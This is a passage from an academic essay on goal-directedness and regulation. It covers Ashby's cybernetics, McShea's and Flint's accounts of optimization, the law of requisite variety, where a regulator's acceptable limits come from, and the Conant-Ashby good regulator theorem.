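The example shows that the marble's motion alone does not determine whether it serves a purpose, but it does not show that regulation needs value. If a family moves out and leaves the heating on, the thermostat goes on compensating for draughts, although no one benefits. Bedau could deny that the thermostat still has a goal, but it is plainly still regulating the temperature.

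### Persistence, plasticity and wide basins

The biologist Daniel McShea (2023) draws no sharp line, and calls behaviour goal-directed to the degree that it is *persistent*, returning to its course after a disturbance, and *plastic*, finding that course from many starting points. He uses *plasticity* in a sense close to Braithwaite's. He attributes both features to a "field", a larger structure that surrounds and directs the moving thing, whereas Ashby uses the word for a set of paths. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) applies the theory to a beetle leaving a dung pile. The beetle's behaviour is plastic because it moves away from the pile wherever it starts. It also needs eyes, nerves and muscles to do this, which is consistent with the theory.

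McShea accepts that the theory applies widely, and argues that most evolutionary trends are goal-directed to some degree. But the theory excludes some behaviour. Nagel had pointed out that the knee-jerk reflex lacks persistence, since the leg kicks only once, even if something blocks it.

The marble is both persistent and plastic, so McShea's theory can separate it from a cat only by degree. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, suggests that goal-directed behaviour arises at intermediate levels of freedom, when a thing's tendency to wander is in balance with the direction its surroundings give it. A marble in a steep bowl hardly wanders, whereas a cat may explore half the room on its way to the fire.

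Alex Flint also treats the difference as one of degree. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), he wanted one definition to cover both a computer program solving a problem and a team of people building a house. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so despite disturbances.

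One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone changes the stored guess from 1.3 to 5 while the program is running, it still ends at 1.414. If someone changes it to −5, the program settles at −1.414. Its basin therefore has an edge, as a valley does, and Flint overstates its robustness when he says that it recovers from any change to the guess.

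By this definition, a ball in a valley is an optimizing system, though a weak one. Moving billiard balls are not, because nudging one changes where they all stop. A satellite is not one either, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. A capped bottle of water also fails to qualify, because its target states, with all the water in the bottle, are the same as its starting states, so the system has not moved towards anything. The bottle is stable by Ashby's definition, however, because that definition only requires a system to stay in its target states, not to reach them.

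Flint's requirement that the target be small also exposes a weakness in Ashby's 1962 argument. A gas that has spread from one corner of a box to fill it has reached equilibrium in the chemist's sense. But nearly all possible arrangements of its molecules are spread out, so the gas has moved from a rare kind of arrangement to a common one. For a similar reason, Flint holds that the universe, as it runs down towards disorder, is at most an extremely weak optimizing system. Whether coming to equilibrium selects a few states from many depends on what one counts as a state.

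To show that the differences are gradual, Flint adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball alone will stop there, but the robot can lift it over. Both systems have the same target, but the one with the robot can reach it despite disturbances that would stop the other.

However, Flint notes that the robot has weaknesses the ball alone lacks, because a tiny change to its memory could disable it or make it carry the ball uphill. Comparing robustness is harder still when the systems have different targets. A marble may recover from a push of ten centimetres and a thermostat from a chill of ten degrees, but no common scale shows which is more robust. McShea's degrees raise the same problem, because they can rank two bowls or two thermostats but do not by themselves rank the marble below the thermostat.

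Some readers may still feel that the ball should not count. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page, discusses such cases under the heading "Attractors as boring optimization" and observes that people usually care about optimization because it is unusual or impressive. That explains why we overlook the ball, but what impresses us depends partly on what we already understand.

### The loop that changes the connections

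The homeostat has a switching loop, which the marble and the thermostat both lack. The loop lets a system acquire a way of regulating rather than having to be built with one. Regulation itself does not require the loop, since an ordinary thermostat regulates temperature without it.

However, an observer who lists the switches among the homeostat's variables will see a larger machine whose field never changes and which comes to rest like the marble. Ashby used this reasoning in 1962 to argue that no system can, strictly speaking, reorganise itself. As Shalizi explains, a rule for changing a system's rule is part of a larger rule.

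But the switches are real parts, and their effect doesn't depend on anyone's list. If someone disconnects them after the machine has found a stable setting, the magnets will still return to the centre after a push. But if someone then reverses a link and makes the machine unstable, it will not recover.

Like the homeostat, a slope of dry sand can change its own field and stop at a stable one. If the slope becomes too steep, grains slide until they reach an arrangement that holds, and this arrangement determines how the next grain will move. But the slope has no regulating loop for this change to repair. The homeostat's switches matter because they restore the magnets' ability to correct one another.

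### Deciding a disputed case

The table applies each proposed line to the three systems. Nagel's condition appears in its tightened form.

| Proposed line | Marble | Thermostat | Homeostat | Kind or degree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby: paths stay within a stated region | yes | yes | yes, at a stable setting | kind, once someone states the region |
| Heylighen and Joslyn: the system must intervene to hold the state | no | yes | yes | kind |
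| Nagel: one can disconnect the response and set it separately | no | yes | yes | kind |
| McShea: persistent and plastic | yes | yes | yes | degree |
| Flint: moves from a wide basin to a small target despite disturbances | yes, weakly | yes | yes, even after some faults in the wiring | degree |
| A second loop that changes the connections | no | no | yes | kind |

Regulation differs in kind from coming to rest. The difference lies in how the system produces its return, so someone who only displaces the system and watches it come back may never see the difference. The experimenter also has to find the part that seems to respond, check whether it changes when the disturbance does, and then disconnect it or hold it still. If the system returns just as well without that part, the part was not responsible. To test for a second loop, the experimenter reverses a link and waits, much as Marina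 did by crossing the muscles of a monkey's eye.

Physiologists have disagreed about whether the body regulates its weight or the weight merely settles. To use invented numbers, suppose that a man burns 30 kilocalories a day for each kilogram he weighs, and eats 2,100 a day. His weight will settle at 70 kilograms, where the two amounts balance. If he overeats until he weighs 80 kilograms, he will burn 2,400 a day. If he then goes back to eating 2,100, he will slowly return to 70 kilograms, even if nothing in his body registers his weight. If his appetite instead falls to 1,800 until the extra weight has gone, something is responding to the change. He returns to 70 kilograms either way, so a physiologist has to measure what he eats to tell which has happened.

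## Who or what sets the limits?

If a man's appetite falls whenever his weight rises above 70 kilograms, something in his body is regulating his weight. But a regulator can hold a variable steady at a harmful value, so 70 kilograms may not be a good weight for him. A stable state is not necessarily a good one either, since a dead rat that has cooled to room temperature is also stable.

Stability can therefore define adaptation only after someone or something has determined the set of acceptable outcomes, η. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby explained in detail how a regulator keeps outcomes inside η. He wrote much less about where η comes from, and his scattered remarks point variously to an observer's convenience, the wishes of a machine's user, and natural selection.

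### Regulation as a game

In Ashby's game, the disturbance (*D*) picks a row of a table, and the regulator (*R*) sees the row and picks a column. *R* wins if the outcome (*E*) belongs to η. The table (*T*) stands for what Ashby called "the hard external world", along with any parts of the body that the regulator has to take as they are.

In a small version of the game, each player picks 0, 1 or 2. The outcome is the sum of the two numbers, minus 3 if the sum is 3 or more. This is addition modulo 3.

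| | *R* plays 0 | *R* plays 1 | *R* plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* plays 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| *D* plays 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *D* plays 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If *R* follows the rule *R* = −*D*, which in this arithmetic means answering 0 with 0, 1 with 2, and 2 with 1, the outcome is always 0. *R* then always wins if η = {0} and always loses if η = {1}, although its moves are the same and the outcome is just as steady in both cases. To win with η = {1}, *R* would have to play 1 − *D*, answering 0 with 1, 1 with 0, and 2 with 2.

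Nothing in the table makes 0 a better outcome than 1. Somebody who watched a thousand rounds could see that *R* keeps the outcome at 0, but could not learn from the table whether 0 counts as winning.

Unlike a change in η, a change in the environment can show up in the outcomes. Suppose that η is still {0} but the outcome is now *D* − *R* instead of *D* + *R*. The old rule then gives 0, 2 and 1 for the three disturbances, so *R* no longer holds the outcome steady. An engineer could see from the outcomes alone that the regulator had stopped working. When only η changes, the outcomes stay the same, so the engineer has to ask someone what the regulator is for.

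Ashby made a similar distinction in 10/6, where he wrote that a good thermostat must keep the temperature within close limits, and that these must be the desired limits. He imagined choosing between two water-baths by testing each for a day and comparing the records. The better bath has the flatter record, from which nobody could tell when hot or cold disturbances arrived. But a bath that stays at exactly 20°C is useless to a customer who needs 37°C.

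### The law of requisite variety

The game also shows how many different moves a regulator needs. In the small table, the three entries in each column are all different, so if *R* makes the same move against two disturbances, it gets two different outcomes. To get the same outcome from both, it has to make a different move against each.

| Moves *R* can make | *R*'s answers to 0, 1 and 2 | Outcomes | Fewest outcomes possible |
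|---|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | three |
| 0 and 2 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 | two |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | one |

In general, if there are *r* disturbances and *c* moves, and no column repeats an entry, at most *c* disturbances can lead to any one outcome. There must then be at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. With three disturbances and two moves this gives 1.5, and since there cannot be half an outcome, the minimum is two. Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities *variety*, and usually measured it by its logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction:

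variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of the regulator's moves

This is Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, which he also stated as "only variety can destroy variety". No experiment could disprove it, because it concerns the possible arrangements of a table. He compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square but three cannot.

The minimum is lower if a column contains the same entry several times, because the environment or the body then does some of the regulating. A tortoise does not need a separate reply to every bite, since its shell makes most bites equally harmless. Ashby contrasted it with a fencer without armour, who needs a different parry for each thrust. The fencer must also see each thrust coming. This explained why the higher animals have sensitive skins and an instinct to explore, which Ashby thought might look paradoxical when avoiding disturbance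 might seem safer. An animal can use what it senses to choose the response that keeps the disturbance away from its essential variables. This need for *R* to vary with *D* also lies behind a later theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby about regulators and models.

The law depends on how many outcomes are acceptable, but not on which ones. In the small table, *R* needs all three moves whether η is {0}, {1} or {2}. Two moves are enough if η is {0, 1}, and one is enough if every outcome is acceptable. An engineer can use the law to work out how many moves a target of a given size requires, but has to get the target from somewhere else.

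### What Ashby took as given

In 10/4 Ashby applies this way of thinking to life and death, using the example of a mouse trying to escape from a cat. The mouse can be in any of *n* states, which include various postures and temperatures, having two ears or one, being in four separate pieces, and being a solution of amino acids in the cat's blood. Ashby lets the first *k* states count as "living mouse". If *n* is 10 and *k* is 5, an encounter that takes the mouse to state 9 has killed it. The mouse is sure to survive if the encounter takes every living state to a living state, which means that the set of living states is stable.

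Ashby writes that we draw the boundary of this set "for various reasons of what is practical and convenient". The mathematics would work equally well if the boundary included state 6 or excluded state 5.

In this passage, Ashby is only deciding how to use the words "living mouse", and a mouse in four pieces cannot run or breed whatever we call it. The difference between living and dead states is real, but so are the differences between being wet and dry, or near the hole and far from it. Using the difference between living and dead to define success, rather than one of the others, is a matter of convenience.

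Ashby is more explicit in 12/1. He remarks that a cat must stay dry and a fish wet, and that a room for incubating must be hot and one for refrigerating cold. We must know such requirements before we can discuss regulation. He then says he assumes throughout the book that "outside considerations have already determined what is to be the goal". His theory of regulation therefore presupposes a goal in sense 2, in which someone must name a target region before the definition applies.

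"Outside" here has to mean outside the theory, because the considerations can lie inside the animal, as when a cat keeps dry without being told to. But Ashby did not insist that they lie inside it. When he describes how a regulator comes to exist, he attributes it to the organism "(or whoever is interested in *E*)".

In 11/14 Ashby adds a third player, a controller *C* that sets the target. In the small game, *R* can always meet *C*'s target by playing *C* − *D*. If *C* sets the target at 1 and *D* plays 2, then *R* plays 2, and the outcome is 1. If *C* sets targets of 0, 1, 0, 2 and 2 in turn, those are the outcomes, whatever *D* plays. A perfect regulator thus gives the controller complete control over the outcome. Ashby's diagram has an arrow from *C* to *R* but none into *C*.

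Ashby returned to the subject in a 1972 paper, "Setting Goals in Cybernetic Systems". Conant (1981) placed it among the papers on flows of information in *Mechanisms of Intelligence*, a collection of Ashby's writings. This fits Ashby's 1956 account, in which setting a goal means sending a message. *C* has to send *R* about 1.6 bits to specify one of three equally likely targets. The number of bits measures how much *C* has to communicate but doesn't explain why *C* would prefer one target to another.

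A system that set η for itself would not avoid this dependence, because it would need some further standard to distinguish a sensible revision of its limits from giving up. In the small game, a regulator stuck at 0 produces all three outcomes, but if it could widen η to {0, 1, 2}, it would never lose again. Ashby therefore had good reason to keep the limits fixed. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, a position paper on AI agents, credit him with an outer loop that redraws the acceptable region when a system keeps leaving it, but his second loop changes the system's connections and leaves the limits unchanged.

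### No organisation is good in itself

In his 1962 paper on self-organizing systems, Ashby applied the same reasoning to how a system's parts are connected. He argued that there is "no such thing as 'good organization' in any absolute sense". Even a memory can be a disadvantage, as he showed with the case of a sewer rat and a rat-catcher. The rat is suspicious of new food and eats only a little of it. The rat-catcher puts out wholesome food in the same place for three days and poisons it on the fourth. A rat with a good memory has by then learned to trust the food, so it eats its fill and dies, whereas a rat with no memory survives because it is still as suspicious as on the first day.

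This example shows that an organisation that is good in one environment can be bad in another. Few biologists would object to that, and it does not make η a matter of choice, because Ashby judges both rats by whether they survive. But the example can also show that goodness depends on η, since the same outcome on the fourth day is a failure for the rat and a success for the rat-catcher.

Ashby often conflated these two kinds of relativity. In aphorisms from his card index, published by the Cybernetics Society, he wrote that every piece of wisdom is the worst folly in the opposite environment, which concerns *T*, and that organisation "exists mostly in the eye of the beholder", which concerns the observer. But a person could accept that no brain suits every environment and still hold that survival is the right test in all of them.

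Ashby's account of intelligence also depends on η. In *What is an intelligent machine?*, he identified the most intelligent processes with goal-seeking ones, which show a high power of "appropriate selection". In the small game, the selection *R* = −*D* is highly appropriate or hopeless, depending on η.

### The observer's choice

Ranulph Glanville, an architect and cybernetician, thought that goals come from the observer. *The purpose of second-order cybernetics* (Glanville, 2004) describes a ship steering for a port. The observer connects the two by treating the port as the ship's goal. Glanville wrote that purpose is a relationship the observer makes and then describes, and is not part of the system.

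*Second-order cybernetics* is the study of systems that include their observers. Glanville argued that observers who belong to the system cannot stand apart from both the ship and the port, so they can never know whether there is a goal. He also thought control in such systems is shared. A thermostat's switch turns the boiler on and off, but the boiler's heat also turns the switch off and on, so neither simply controls the other.

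The point about thermostats is correct but incomplete, because the loop between switch and boiler doesn't include the dial. Someone outside the loop sets the dial, and its setting determines the temperature at which the switch and boiler settle.

In *A Ship without a Rudder*, Glanville offered a more general argument. We judge the stability of a yacht's course against the buoy it is heading for. The buoy can serve as a reference only if it is stable too, and if stability always requires a goal, the buoy needs a goal of its own. That goal needs another, and so on, unless the series forms a circle. Glanville concluded that every goal must have a goal, and that anything stable must be assumed to have one, even if nobody can see it.

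The weak step is the claim that stability always requires a goal. A buoy stays in place because a chain fixes it to the sea bed, and a sailor can steer by it without supposing that it has a goal. Glanville acknowledged that he was extending the definition of a stable system so that calling a system stable implies a goal. Under that definition, a cube resting on a table has a goal too, so having a goal no longer distinguishes a steered yacht from the cube.

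Glanville's more modest claim, that an observer decides which state to treat as the goal, can be defended without the regress. A cat freezes to death at the same temperature whoever is watching, but a supporter of Glanville can reply that the observer contributes the judgement that freezing is a failure. Ashby's example of a cat and a mouse shows that this judgement is not automatic. The two animals share one table of outcomes but have opposite acceptable sets, since the cat succeeds when the mouse leaves the set of living states. A biologist who describes the mouse's death as a failure of regulation is using the mouse's acceptable set.

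Psychiatry is a more serious case. In the preface to his 1956 book, Ashby wrote that his purpose throughout was to find the principles for restoring "normal function" to a patient. A doctor treating a fever can usually take the meaning of "normal" for granted, but a psychiatrist often cannot. The official manual of American psychiatry listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. Psychiatrists changed η when they removed it, although the people concerned were the same as before.

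However, observers who also want to predict behaviour cannot choose η freely. Someone who supposed that the mouse was trying to be eaten would expect it to run towards the cat. Behaviour therefore limits the choice, but it cannot define success, because if we infer η from what a regulator does, we will always find that it does what it should. If a gun regularly fired 100 metres behind the plane, we would conclude that it was aiming there. To call the gun faulty, we need a standard that comes from something other than its present behaviour.

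### Designers and users

For a machine, the designer or user can tell us what the limits are. A cabinet that holds its contents at 12°C is a good wine cabinet but a broken incubator, and which one it is depends entirely on what somebody made or bought it for.

The English cybernetician Gordon Pask distinguished the purpose *for* a system from the purpose *in* it. A farmer may keep a dog to deter burglars, which is the purpose for the dog. The purpose in the dog is what the dog itself is trying to do, which may be to chase strangers off the yard or only to earn its dinner. The two purposes can conflict, as when a burglar gives the dog a steak so that it will let him in.

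In *The Meaning of Cybernetics in the Behavioural Sciences* (1969), Pask also divided goal-directed systems by how an observer can find out their goals. He called systems like the dog *taciturn*. Either an observer has to work out their goals from outside, or the designer has to build the goals in. He called other systems *language-oriented*, because people can ask or instruct them to adopt a goal, and they can describe their goals in the same language. If the farmer hires a night watchman, he can tell him to guard the back gate, and the watchman can answer that he is more worried about the barn. They can then settle η in conversation, without either of them having fixed it beforehand.

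This improves on Glanville's account because it explains how an observer can be wrong about a goal. An observer who thinks that the watchman is guarding the gate can ask him and be corrected. But people also misreport their own goals. In one of the aphorisms published by the Cybernetics Society, Ashby wrote that people can describe only those events in their brains that reach a "verbalising center". Pask's supporters could reply that reports are not the only evidence. If the watchman moves to the barn when the farmer asks him to, the request has changed what he does, whereas the farmer could not redirect the dog by talking to it about the barn.

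The main objection to treating the designer as the source of η is that nobody designed the cat. Ashby never suggested that anyone did, and the proper reply is to restrict this answer to machines. Some problems remain, since designers and users can want different things from the same machine, and their wishes also need a source. Ashby's controller *C* picks a target and *R* acts to reach it, but *C* is usually a person, who keeps a room at 20°C because people are uncomfortable at 10°C. Tracing a thermostat's η back to its source therefore leads to an animal with essential variables.

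### Natural selection

Ashby's answer for animals was natural selection. In 10/3 he argues that lifelessness on the early earth was almost a state of equilibrium, but an unstable one. Some compounds of carbon and nitrogen reproduce themselves, so once one had appeared, more would follow. By his estimate, two thousand million years of elimination had since removed the forms that could not survive. No one chose the limits on a cat's body temperature. Animals whose bodies let it stray too far left fewer descendants, and today's cats have inherited the mechanisms of the ones that did better.

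In 10/5 Ashby says that certain "gene-patterns", rather than individual organisms, survive over long periods. The gene-patterns most likely to last build a defence between themselves and a dangerous world, such as the tortoise's shell or the human brain. In the language of the game, selection favours gene-patterns that put a good regulator between the disturbances and the essential variables.

In several aphorisms published by the Cybernetics Society, Ashby wrote that the goals of a species are what natural selection has driven it to, and that the species itself is "fundamentally aimless (it finds its goals as it goes along)". This offers a way out of Glanville's regress. The watchman has a goal because the farmer gave him one, and the farmer has needs because of his ancestry, but the selection that shaped his ancestors had no goal, so the series ends there.

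Philosophers have since developed this idea into a theory of biological function. Karen Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, held that the function of a part is whatever it did in the past that led selection to preserve it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals with hearts outbred others because of the pumping, so pumping is the heart's function. The theory involves no backward causation, since it explains an animal's kidneys by the filtering that its ancestors' kidneys did.

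It also provides a standard that does not depend on present behaviour. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on its history, so we can say that it is failing. Neither the inaccurate gun nor an observer who saw only its shots could supply such a standard.

Donald Davidson's "Swampman" has become the standard objection. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by coincidence, an exact copy of him. Suppose the lightning produced a copy of a cat instead. The copy has no ancestors, so according to the theory its heart has no function and can't malfunction. Yet the copy would behave like any other cat, and it would die if its heart stopped.

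Ruth Millikan replied to cases like this in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). She explained that she was proposing a theory of what functions are, not analysing how people use the word. Such a theory may overrule our intuitions about imaginary cases, just as chemistry may overrule our intuitions about what counts as water. This is a reasonable defence of her theory, but it is less helpful for finding the source of η. The copy would freeze at the same temperature as the original, because its lack of history makes no difference to which states will kill it. Selection explains how cats came to have their limits, but the limits themselves depend on how a cat's body works now, and those who trace norms to self-production start there.

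A further objection is that selection does not always favour what is good for the individual. Pacific salmon swim up rivers to spawn and die soon afterwards. If η is whatever selection has favoured, a salmon that spawns and dies has succeeded, and one that stays safely in the sea has failed. Ashby could welcome part of this result, because a bird that risked its life to feed its chicks could not count as adapted under his 1952 definition but can under a standard based on the survival of gene-patterns. But he would then have two acceptable sets for one animal, because the states that keep the bird alive are not always those that preserve its genes.

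Selection by human beings widens the gap between what a trait was selected for and what is good for the animal. Breeders have selected bulldogs for flat faces, and many bulldogs overheat because they cannot pant efficiently. On the selected-effects theory, one function of the flat face is to please breeders. It performs this function very well while letting body temperature, an essential variable, go outside its limits. Natural selection involves no wishes, but it too can favour traits that are not good for the animal. It can therefore explain how an animal comes to have a target region that nobody named, but it does not show that the region is good for the animal, which a goal in sense 3 requires.

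### Is it a defect that success is relative to η?

A breeder, a vet and an evolutionary biologist may each judge the same bulldog by a different η. A critic could conclude that "adaptive" is not an objective term and that Ashby's definition fails.

Success in the small game is relative to η in the same way that velocity is relative to a frame of reference, and neither is a matter of opinion. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train may be moving at 1 metre a second relative to the train and 31 metres a second relative to the track, and anyone can check the velocity once the frame is stated. Similarly, whether *R* = −*D* succeeds has no answer until someone specifies η, and then it has exactly one.

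Choosing η, the set of acceptable states, is like choosing a frame of reference. Suppose a train slows from 30 to 20 metres a second. Relative to a car travelling alongside in the same direction at 40, the train's speed has risen from 10 to 20. Whether the train has sped up or slowed down depends on the frame, but in both frames its velocity has changed by 10 metres a second towards the rear. Similarly, whether the kitten's behaviour *improves* as it grows up depends on η. If we chose burnt skin as the acceptable state, the grown cat would be a worse regulator than the kitten. But whatever η we choose, the cat's skin temperature varies less than the kitten's would under the same changes in the fire.

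Every behaviour is successful for some set of acceptable outcomes η, since we can always choose the outcomes that the behaviour happens to produce. Similarly, every object is at rest in some frame, namely the one that moves with it. This is not a problem for physicists, because they do not try to explain anything by saying that an object is at rest without naming a frame. Ashby was not always so careful. His 1952 definition specifies an acceptable set, but his 1962 selection argument does not, so calling every system that settles down "adapted" tells us very little.

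A critic may still object that the choice of frame makes no difference to the train, whereas a cat will die if its temperature leaves certain limits. This suggests that one η is special in a way that no frame is.

However, although velocity is always relative, a frame can be special for a particular question. An aeroplane stalls if it flies too slowly relative to the air, whatever its speed over the ground. Because of the way wings work, a pilot who is worried about stalling has to use the air as the frame of reference. The limits of survival can be special in the same way. Anyone who asks whether a cat will go on living has to use them, and the cat's body determines what they are.

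This is all Ashby needed to explain how a kitten comes to keep its skin temperature within limits. It doesn't explain why staying within those limits matters to the cat. A biologist could know exactly which temperatures would kill a cat and still not have explained why dying would be bad for it.

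## Must the goal be represented inside the system?

The temperatures that would kill a cat depend on its body, and would be the same even if nothing in its brain represented them. Ashby's definition of adaptation requires only such limits, while MacKay's account also requires a criterion inside the system. The two accounts therefore differ on any system that keeps a variable within limits but contains no such criterion.

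### The cat at the empty mousehole

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two difficulties for definitions of purpose that mention only behaviour and its results. One is that behaviour can have a goal it fails to reach. A cat may crouch for an hour at a mousehole with no mouse in it. Most people would say it is waiting for a mouse, but the definition by Rosenblueth and colleagues requires its behaviour to be correlated with a mouse, and there is none. Braithwaite's definition has a similar problem, because an empty hole is not among the circumstances that lead to a caught mouse. In *Teleology*, Tugby (2024) considers goal failure the most serious problem for this family of definitions.

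A defender can reply that the cat *would* have caught a mouse if there had been one. But this reply worsens Scheffler's other difficulty, that one act may fit several goals. The cat would also have caught a vole, or drunk a saucer of cream if somebody had pushed one out of the hole. If a goal is whatever the cat would obtain in suitable circumstances, the cat's crouching is directed at mice, voles and cream alike.

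Past successes can narrow the choice of goal. According to Tugby, Christopher Boorse defined an organ's normal function by what organs of its kind typically do. Even a pandemic that stopped most hearts would not change the heart's function, as long as the statistics covered a long enough period. Similarly, cats that crouch at holes have often caught mice and have hardly ever got cream. This explains how a cat at an empty mousehole can be trying to catch a mouse, but not how anyone can pursue a goal that nobody has ever reached. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold, with no past success to define their goal. Nissen raised the problem of impossible goals in *Wright on teleological descriptions of goal-directed behavior* (1983), as an objection to Larry Wright's attempt to explain goal-directed behaviour by its consequences.

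An inner criterion accounts for failure more easily, because it exists whether or not the mouse does. Suppose the cat's brain compares what the cat sees with a stored pattern. The pattern is there for the whole hour, and the cat keeps waiting as long as nothing matches it. An alchemist likewise has an idea of gold to compare with whatever is in the crucible.

The criterion helps less when one act fits several goals. An experimenter could offer the waiting cat some cream, a vole and a toy mouse on a string. If the cat ignores the cream but pounces on the vole and the toy, the pattern may be something like "small, furry and moving", which a real mouse also matches. To say that the cat is waiting for a mouse and the toy has fooled it, we need some further standard, such as what nourishes cats or what their ancestors hunted. MacKay's heater with the misreading thermometer raised the same problem,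 since nothing in the comparison itself made the thermometer wrong.

Tugby proposes a different solution, based on powers. A glass has the power to break even if it never does, and similarly a system might be directed towards an end it never reaches. A cat could then have a goal without storing any pattern. But Tugby thinks powers may be irreducibly teleological. If they are, an explanation based on them would break Ashby's rule against starting from purposes.

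### What makes it a goal, and how we can tell

The biologist Ernst Mayr also placed the goal inside the organism, but in its genes. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that for Mayr a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it to an endpoint. The program exists before the process starts, so no later event has to cause an earlier one. Mayr counted the salmon's return to its native stream as goal-directed in this sense. He reserved "purposive" for behaviour in which the animal also mentally represents the goal.

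Nagel objected that we cannot observe the program, so we must have some other way of judging whether a process is goal-directed. He concluded that the definition of goal-directedness should refer to behaviour. Okasha replies that Nagel confused what makes something goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. Parents recognise measles by the rash, for example, but a virus makes it measles. So even if a goal consists of something inside the system, behaviour may be good evidence for it.

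The animal behaviour researcher David McFarland distinguished three kinds of system by their internal workings, according to *Guilty Robots*, a short review of his book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*. Three imaginary robots near a lamp illustrate them.

| McFarland's term | Meaning | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| goal-achieving | changes its behaviour when it reaches the goal | wanders at random and stops when its sensor is brightly lit |
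| goal-seeking | works towards a goal that nothing inside it represents | has each light sensor wired to the wheel on the opposite side |
| goal-directed | uses a representation of the goal | stores the light level 500 and moves until its sensor reads 500 |

The cross-wired robot needs no stored value. If the lamp is on its left, the left sensor receives more light and drives the right wheel faster, which turns the robot to the left. The robot ends up facing the lamp, but no part of it represents the lamp or the state of facing it. It therefore has no goal on MacKay's account, although it can be stable by Ashby's definition.

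The homeostat only partly fits each of these terms. At a stable setting its magnets return to the centre, although no part of the machine stands for the centre, so in this respect it is goal-seeking. Its switches stop moving when the magnets come back inside 45°, much as the wandering robot stops under the lamp. The relay that closes at 45° also resembles MacKay's criterion, because it affects where the machine can settle and the magnets' movements do not alter it. But the relay marks a limit rather than a target, and the switch does not choose settings likely to reduce a mismatch.

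In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), which records a debate among three scientists and three philosophers, McFarland questioned whether the scientific study of animal behaviour has any use for the concepts of goal-directed and intentional behaviour. The philosopher Alan Montefiore replied that we cannot explain people's meaningful use of language without them. Both could be right, since a moth that flies to a lamp may be like the cross-wired robot even if a person using language is not.

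### Every good regulator must be a model

Late in his career Ashby proved a theorem that seems to bring him closer to MacKay. Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that building a model is necessary for making a regulator.

Conant and Ashby begin with regulation as Sommerhoff and Ashby had already described it, in which a regulator responds to every disturbance so that the outcome falls in a set *G* of good outcomes. In their example, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant, and *G* contains the outcomes in which the shot hits the bird.

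For the proof, however, they measure success by *entropy*. If outcome *z* occurs with probability *p*(*z*), the entropy of the outcomes is

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

The entropy of the outcomes, *H*(*Z*), is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied. A regulator is optimal if it makes *H*(*Z*) as small as possible. Conant and Ashby preferred entropy because it also works for outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

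Conant and Ashby assume that the system's state and the regulator's action together determine the outcome, and that each state has a fixed probability. They describe the regulator by the probability of each action in each state, which allows its actions to depend on the state. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so there is a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions.

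Suppose an unregulated room is at 15, 20 or 25°C, each on a third of days. A regulator can raise or lower the temperature by any whole number of degrees up to 10. It adds 5 on cold days and does nothing on mild ones, but on hot days it subtracts either 5 or 4, depending on a coin toss.

| What the regulator does on hot days | Share of days at 20°C | Share of days at 21°C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
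| subtracts 4 every time | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.92 bits |
| tosses a coin | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.65 bits |
| subtracts 5 every time | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |

The coin-tossing regulator is not optimal, because it could lower the entropy by always choosing the action that leads to the more common outcome. The main step of the proof generalises this argument. Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to *z*₁ and sometimes one that leads to *z*₂. If it shifts some probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall, the distribution becomes more uneven and the entropy falls. So an optimal regulator can use several actions in one state only if they all lead to the same outcome. For example, it might switch at random between two identical heaters. We can drop one heater without changing any outcome, and we can remove redundant actions in the same way until each state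 has exactly one.

In the room, the resulting mapping is a list of three entries: at 15 add 5, at 20 do nothing, at 25 subtract 5. In the theorem, "model" means only a mapping like this one, which contains no simulation of the weather or the walls. The mapping need not even distinguish one state from another. In a cellar that stays at 20°C whatever the weather, the best regulator does nothing in every state, and that is also a mapping.

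Conant and Ashby knew that the word "model" was ambiguous. They remarked that one could make almost any assertion about models true by adjusting the definitions, and they acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models but are unnecessarily complicated. They still concluded that the brain must model its environment. That is true in their sense of the word and under the conditions they state, but it does not follow that the brain contains anything like a map.

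### The missing set of good outcomes

The theorem implies even less about goals because, as in Ashby's game, a steady outcome need not be a good one. In the example, eleven regulators have zero entropy, one for each constant temperature from 15 to 25°C, and all of them are both optimal and models.

If regulators are ranked by low entropy, one that fails can even rank above one that succeeds. Suppose the acceptable set η runs from 19 to 21°C. A regulator that gives 19, 20 and 21°C on the three kinds of day always succeeds, but its entropy is 1.58 bits. One that always gives 15°C never succeeds, and its entropy is zero.

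The set *G*, which separated hits from misses at the start of the paper, has no role in the proof. Conant and Ashby noticed that very different distributions of outcomes can have the same minimal entropy. They assumed there was only one such distribution, because they thought considering more would complicate the proof without essentially changing it. They were right about the proof, which works for each of the eleven regulators separately, but choosing among those regulators means choosing a goal.

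A regulator can therefore have a model of the system without a representation of the goal, and vice versa. The list that keeps the room at 20°C matches weather with actions but has no entry for the target temperature. MacKay's heater has a contact set at 20°C but no such list.

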